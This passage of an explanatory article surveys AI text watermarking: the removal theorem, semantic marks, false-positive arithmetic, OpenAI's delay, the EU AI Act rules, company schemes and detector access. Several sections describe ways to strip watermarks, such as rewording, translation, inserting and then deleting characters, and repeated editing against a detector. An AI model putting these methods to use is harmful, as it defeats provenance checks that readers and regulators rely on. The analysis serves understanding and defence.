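In the proof, an attacker repeatedly makes such changes and keeps only those that leave the answer good. By the second assumption, the final text is almost independent of the first, as if someone had picked a good answer without seeing the marked one. A detector that still reported a watermark would also report one in many good answers that never had it, so a detector with few false positives must miss the final text. The argument does not depend on how the watermark works, and the attacker doesn't need the key.

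The first assumption is fairly easy to accept, since language models can already grade answers. The second is more doubtful, because small changes may not reach every good answer in a feasible time. An essay for a policy and an essay against it may both be good, but an essay partway between them contradicts itself, so the attacker would reject it. If the only way to get from one to the other were to change ten sentences at once, and each had a one in ten chance of changing in the right way, the attacker would need about ten billion attempts.

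This objection does little to defend watermarks that rely on word choice. An attacker can replace all the wording without changing which side the text argues, and that is enough to remove the mark. Zhang and colleagues used their method to remove the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues with only minor loss of quality. They also expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. The objection better supports watermarks placed in features that rewording doesn't change.

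The theorem concerns an attacker who is willing to make a long series of changes and check each result. Watermarks can still be useful against people who make less effort, and many will simply paste what the model gave them.

### Semantic watermarks

Semantic watermarks put the signal in the meaning of a text instead of its exact words. Neural networks represent meaning as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. In August 2026 Aaronson noted recent progress in watermarking these vectors. He wrote that the approach "actually seems to work", though without theoretical guarantees, and hoped that it would make watermarks much harder to remove.

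A simple design shows why this could help. The software uses a key to divide the space of possible meanings into many regions and marks half of them as favoured. For each sentence, it generates drafts until one falls in a favoured region, which takes two drafts on average. The detector counts the sentences in favoured regions. About half the sentences in unmarked text are favoured by chance, so an unmarked text of 20 sentences has 16 or more favoured ones only about 0.6 per cent of the time. If a paraphrase moves a fifth of the sentences in a marked text of that length into new regions at random, 18 are still favoured on average, even if no five-token sequence from the original survives.

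One drawback of this design is that each sentence supplies only one piece of evidence, whereas Aaronson's scheme gets a score from every token. An unmarked text of six sentences has a 1 in 64 chance of getting a perfect result, which is too high for a 1 per cent false positive rate. Discarding drafts also changes the model's probabilities, as a strict green list does. Factual answers are even harder to watermark, because the date of a battle can be worded in many ways but only one date is correct.

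The impossibility theorem applies to semantic watermarks whenever its assumptions hold. Their best defence is that the second assumption may fail, because an attacker who must preserve the meaning cannot move freely among all good answers. But many users don't need to preserve the meaning exactly. A student who needs a good essay on a set question, for example, may not mind if the examples change. Semantic watermarks may therefore be considerably harder to remove, but not impossible.

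### False positives

The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on how many of the texts carry a watermark, as well as on the false positive rate. Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays, of which 100 are unedited output from the watermarked model, and the detector finds 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 80 marked essays and about 9 unmarked ones, so roughly one flag in ten is wrong. If only 10 of the essays came from the model, the detector would flag 8 marked essays and about 10 unmarked ones, so more than half of the flags would be wrong.

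The test gives the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high as the text being tested. Anthropic describes its key as a way to find the likelihood that Claude partly wrote a text, but calculating that likelihood also requires an estimate of how common Claude's text is among the texts being tested.

Repeated tests make the problem worse. Each provider has its own key, so someone who wants to check for any AI system must run many tests. With 20 independent keys and a false positive rate of 1 per cent for each, the chance of at least one false positive on an unmarked text is

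1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

The usual remedy is to make each test stricter. A false-positive rate of 0.05 per cent per key brings the total chance of a false positive back to about 1 per cent, but each test then needs about 65 per cent more text by Aaronson's bound.

The calculated rate also assumes that the scores are independent, which is false when text repeats. In Aaronson's scheme, the same five tokens always produce the same score. If an unmarked text of 100 tokens consists of one ten-token phrase repeated ten times, a few scores that are high by chance count ten times each, and the chance of exceeding the 1 per cent threshold rises to about 20 per cent. A detector can avoid this error by counting each five-token sequence only once.

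Operators can also decline to answer in borderline cases. Hamamoto notes that Google's detector for SynthID-Text has three possible results: watermarked, not watermarked and uncertain.

### What a detected mark proves

Even a correct detection doesn't show that a model was the author. According to Anthropic, a mark means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but the detector can't tell whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. For example, if a novelist writes a book in Hungarian and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word of it, so the detector would flag it. If Claude writes a story in English and a human translates it into Hungarian, the watermark disappears and the detector would not flag the translation.

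Summaries can carry a mark for the same reason, even though their facts and ideas come from someone else. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes similar limits for textGrain. A positive result does not establish who wrote a text, how much a person edited it, who owns it or whether it is accurate.

A watermark also does not guarantee that the text keeps its original meaning. A watermark that survives light editing will survive the addition of a single "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning. Hamamoto warns that forgers could also imitate a provider's watermark, so that the company is blamed for text its model never produced.

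Failure to detect a mark proves even less. The text may be too short or too heavily edited. It may also come from an older model that did not add watermarks, or from another company's model, whose mark requires a different key.

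## Why did OpenAI hold the watermark back, and why are companies now using such watermarks?

OpenAI had a prototype watermark in the winter of 2022 but did not announce one for ChatGPT's text until October 2026, after EU law had begun to require it. By then Google had been marking Gemini's text for about two years, and Anthropic had started marking Claude's.

### OpenAI's decision

The Wall Street Journal reported on the decision in August 2024, based on internal OpenAI documents. The documents reportedly described the watermark as 99.9 per cent effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text, but that figure is hard to interpret without a text length and a false positive rate. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* adds that the technology had been ready for nearly a year.

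*There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes the Journal's account of two OpenAI surveys from April 2023. In the worldwide survey, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the survey of ChatGPT users, 69 per cent expected cheating detection to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't.

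These results are compatible, because most people would like to check other people's text but fewer want others to check theirs. Search Engine Journal reports that almost 30 per cent would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark, but leaves out the condition that a rival had none. The survey does not estimate how many would do so if every competitor marked its text too.

OpenAI gave its reasons on 4 August 2024, in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It had put images, audio and video first because people widely considered them riskier. It called its text watermark highly accurate but easy for bad actors to circumvent. It said they could do so by translating or rewording the text, or by asking the model to insert a special character between all the words and then deleting those characters. The last method works on schemes that compute their random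 numbers from the preceding tokens, because deleting the characters changes those tokens.

OpenAI also worried that the watermark would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. If they had ChatGPT polish a draft, the text would be marked, while a fluent writer wouldn't need that help. The detector would correctly identify ChatGPT's involvement, but teachers or employers could wrongly treat any mark as proof of cheating.

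OpenAI was considering metadata as an alternative. It expected this cryptographically signed record of where a text came from to produce no false positives. A watermark detector that wrongly flags only one human essay in 10,000 would still flag 1,000 out of ten million. But metadata is lost when someone pastes the words into a new document, so it would not identify an essay that a student copied from ChatGPT.

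Aaronson writes that OpenAI's leaders were mostly concerned that customers would dislike the watermark and leave for a model without one. The 2024 update does not mention this concern, but the survey question about a rival shows that the company had considered it. OpenAI now leaves its watermark off by default outside the EU, but this doesn't settle which reason mattered most, because either fear of losing customers or doubts about the technology could explain it.

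### The collective-action problem

If only one of two equally good chatbots marks its text, students who fear detection can switch to the other. The company that marks its text loses customers, and teachers gain little because students keep cheating with unmarked text. Willison therefore argued in 2024 that a watermark was both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage for the company that added it. If both companies marked their text, students would have no reason to switch.

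A voluntary agreement could solve this problem if each company were willing to watermark its text as long as the others did. It would fail if a company saw its rivals' watermarks as a chance to win their customers. In that case the companies would need a rule imposed from outside, with penalties for breaking it.

Google went ahead without such a rule and put SynthID-Text into Gemini. Aaronson complains that Google heavily restricted who could detect the mark, so it was of limited use to his academic colleagues. The restriction probably also reduced the commercial risk, since students have little reason to avoid a watermark that their teachers can't check.

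The fear of losing customers returned when Anthropic announced its watermarking plans in August 2026. TechRadar's *'New models will mark AI-generated content from day one'* carried a headline quoting a prediction that Claude was "about to start hemorrhaging customers". But by then EU law applied to Anthropic's competitors too, so customers who wanted unmarked text would have fewer alternatives.

### From voluntary promises to EU law

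In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety. They promised to develop watermarks or other records of origin for audio and visual content, but not for text. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 also exempts text. Aaronson had hoped that the state would solve the collective-action problem by making watermarks compulsory, and he was disappointed by the exemption. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, suggests that the California law may be a further reason for Anthropic's marking, which could be true of images but not of text.

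Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but the article does not prescribe a method. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

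The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, so Anthropic began with new models and added the older ones over the following months.

A Code of Practice, published in June 2026, sets out one way to comply. Companies choose whether to sign it, but those that don't must still obey Article 50(2). According to Anthropic, about 190 organisations had signed by the time it described its watermark in August. The Code makes three demands that bear on text:

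- Signatories mark generated text longer than 200 tokens.
- Their terms of service forbid users to remove the mark, as ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* explains.
- They give eligible organisations access to a detector. Anthropic's examples are regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups.

The ban on removing the watermark is a weak safeguard because the terms of service bind the account holder, and marked text can reach people who never agreed to them.

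The legal duty also differs from what the watermarks do in practice. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that the Act exempts text that a model has only proofread, but Claude's watermark can appear in such text. This matters less than it seems, because light proofreading usually leaves too little of the mark to detect. A separate labelling rule allows a publisher to print an article written entirely by AI without a visible label if the text is under human editorial control.

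A study for the European Commission (2026) assessed how well existing techniques meet the Act's requirements and found them promising. One of its criteria is interoperability, meaning whether a single detection system could work for every provider. Current watermarks are far from meeting this criterion because each company uses its own key and often its own method.

### The companies' watermarks compared

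The table is current as of early December 2026. Codex is OpenAI's coding tool, and an API is an interface that lets other companies' software use a model.

| Company | Text that carries the mark | Method | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's text | SynthID-Text | Restricted |
| Anthropic | Text from all the Claude models on its list, worldwide | A version of SynthID-Text | Private preview for eligible organisations |
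| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, in a gradual rollout; API text worldwide if the customer opts in | textGrain | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

The Decoder reported that Google has also released SynthID-Text as open-source software. Other developers can use the method with their own keys, but this does not let them read Gemini's mark.

Anthropic traces its method to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. The company marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region, though it is still looking at other approaches. Worldwide marking benefits European readers, who also see text that people generate elsewhere. By early December, Anthropic listed the watermark as available on its older models too, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The warning about changed sampling settings applies to six of the older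 models.

OpenAI chose to introduce its watermark in the EU first. Rijo reports that the company said it wanted "room to learn from real-world use and feedback" before making any watermark a global default. It promised to reach eligible EU users on all plans within weeks of 5 October but did not explain what makes a user's text eligible. On 6 November the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) still described the mark as "EU-first, rolling out". API customers can turn it on for selected models, which leaves each business to decide how to meet its own obligations.

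textGrain is not Aaronson's scheme, although it also uses a key and the preceding text to influence word choices. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's paper on it, explained the difference in an interview with Fan (樊, 2026), published as *AI写的字，开始自带"暗号"*. Suppose a model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold". In Li's simplified example, half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 per cent and the other half lower it to 30. The average over keys is still 50 per cent, and with any one key both words remain possible. Under Aaronson's rule, the key and context would determine the word completely.

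textGrain measures this remaining freedom as entropy and sets a budget for how much the watermark may use up. In Li's example, the unmarked choice has an entropy of about 0.69, and a 70 to 30 choice has about 0.61. The watermark therefore costs 0.08, or 12 per cent of the entropy, while Aaronson's rule uses all of it. Lower cost means more varied answers to repeated prompts, but also less evidence from each token. A detector can't, on average, learn more from a word choice than the entropy that the key removed.

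*Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French company Mistral on 2 December 2026, describes the recent watermark most similar to Aaronson's. It also uses the Gumbel-max trick with keyed numbers, and it picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request so that not everyone gets the same answer to the same prompt. Mistral detected 91 to 95 per cent of marked 256-token responses at a target false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

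Mistral also found its system easier to detect than textGrain and SynthID-Text, with a similar loss of variety. But textGrain had compared favourably in OpenAI's own tests, so the ranking remains uncertain.

### Who should be able to use a detector?

Aaronson's academic colleagues have been "begging" him for a way to find out whether students are using AI to cheat. He understood Anthropic's August announcement to mean that anyone would be able to check a text, but so far the company has offered only a private preview. A university can request access as an educational organisation, but it is unclear how a teacher acting alone could get it.

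The main argument against open access to the detector is that it would help people remove the mark. Li told Fan that an attacker could submit a text, rewrite part of it and submit it again until the detector found nothing. For example, a student could replace a tenth of the words with synonyms, check whether the edits had worked, and try a different set if they hadn't. OpenAI measured a 66 per cent detection rate after such edits, so if the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three would be 1 − 0.66³, or about 71 per cent.

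Restricting access to the detector does little against an attacker who has another model rewrite the whole text. It mainly keeps light editing risky. Li suggests that any wider access should come with limits on who may use the detector and how often, and with rules for interpreting the results. A detector that gave only a yes or no would also help an attacker less than one that gave a score, because a score would show which edits had weakened the mark.

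OpenAI says it keeps its text detector off the public web because the detector could produce false positives and miss watermarks. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the company's public checker for images and audio. The weaker reliability of text detection explains this difference better than the risk that repeated testing could help someone remove a watermark, because that risk also applies to images.

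But if access is restricted so that a university can run the detector and an accused student can't, the student has no independent way to challenge the result. Letting accused people request a second test through an appeals body would address this without giving everyone unlimited attempts.

### The case for and against watermarking

Zvi Mowshowitz called his August 2026 post on the subject *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good*. He accepts that people can remove the marks but, as Aaronson reports, still expects watermarking to be a net benefit. The case for it is that even a modest benefit could justify it, since a watermark that preserves the model's probabilities should not make prose worse, and Anthropic describes the effect on speed as negligible.

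Li told Fan that textGrain is mainly useful against direct copying and pasting. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes analysts at the research company Gartner who expect the new transparency rules to make it harder to pass off AI text as one's own.

Critics reply that the people who do the most harm will make the extra effort to avoid a watermark. Soon after Anthropic's announcement, according to CREATe, a developer named Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. People can also run an open model on their own computer with sampling software that adds no mark. EU rules can require a company to mark the text it serves, but they can't ensure that every downloaded copy of a model does the same.

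This is a strong objection to relying on watermarks against organised propaganda, where one technically competent person can remove the marks from thousands of posts. It is weaker for student cheating, because each student has to make the effort separately. Willison's argument that cheats could choose an unmarked chatbot has also weakened as more large providers mark their text.

A second objection comes from Danylo Yakymenko, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, who fears that watermark laws will help large AI companies entrench their position. Compliance does cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and whoever holds the key decides who can check for the mark. Open-source releases, such as the one OpenAI plans for textGrain, reduce the cost by saving smaller companies the work of designing a watermark. They don't change who controls checking, because the keys stay secret. The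 Code requires some outside access, but OpenAI still decides on each application itself.

Privacy is the remaining worry. Another commenter, AlexT, predicted that companies would eventually put user IDs into their watermarks. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key contains anything that could identify a user, an organisation or a chat. OpenAI says that its detector doesn't reveal such information either.

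These are promises about how the companies use the technology, since a watermark could carry such information. Aaronson has said it could include the model's name and a few other bits, perhaps a timestamp. A provider could also give each user a separate key and test a text against all of them. With a million users, each test would need a false positive rate a million times lower to keep the overall rate at 1 per cent. By Aaronson's bound, the text would then need to be only four times as long.

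Outsiders could test for this kind of tracking in Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text, where repeated contexts reveal which words a key makes more likely. Two users could send the same prompt many times from separate accounts and compare how often each opening word appeared. If the frequencies consistently differed between the accounts, the accounts would probably have different keys. The test would not work on an undetectable watermark like that of Christ and colleagues.
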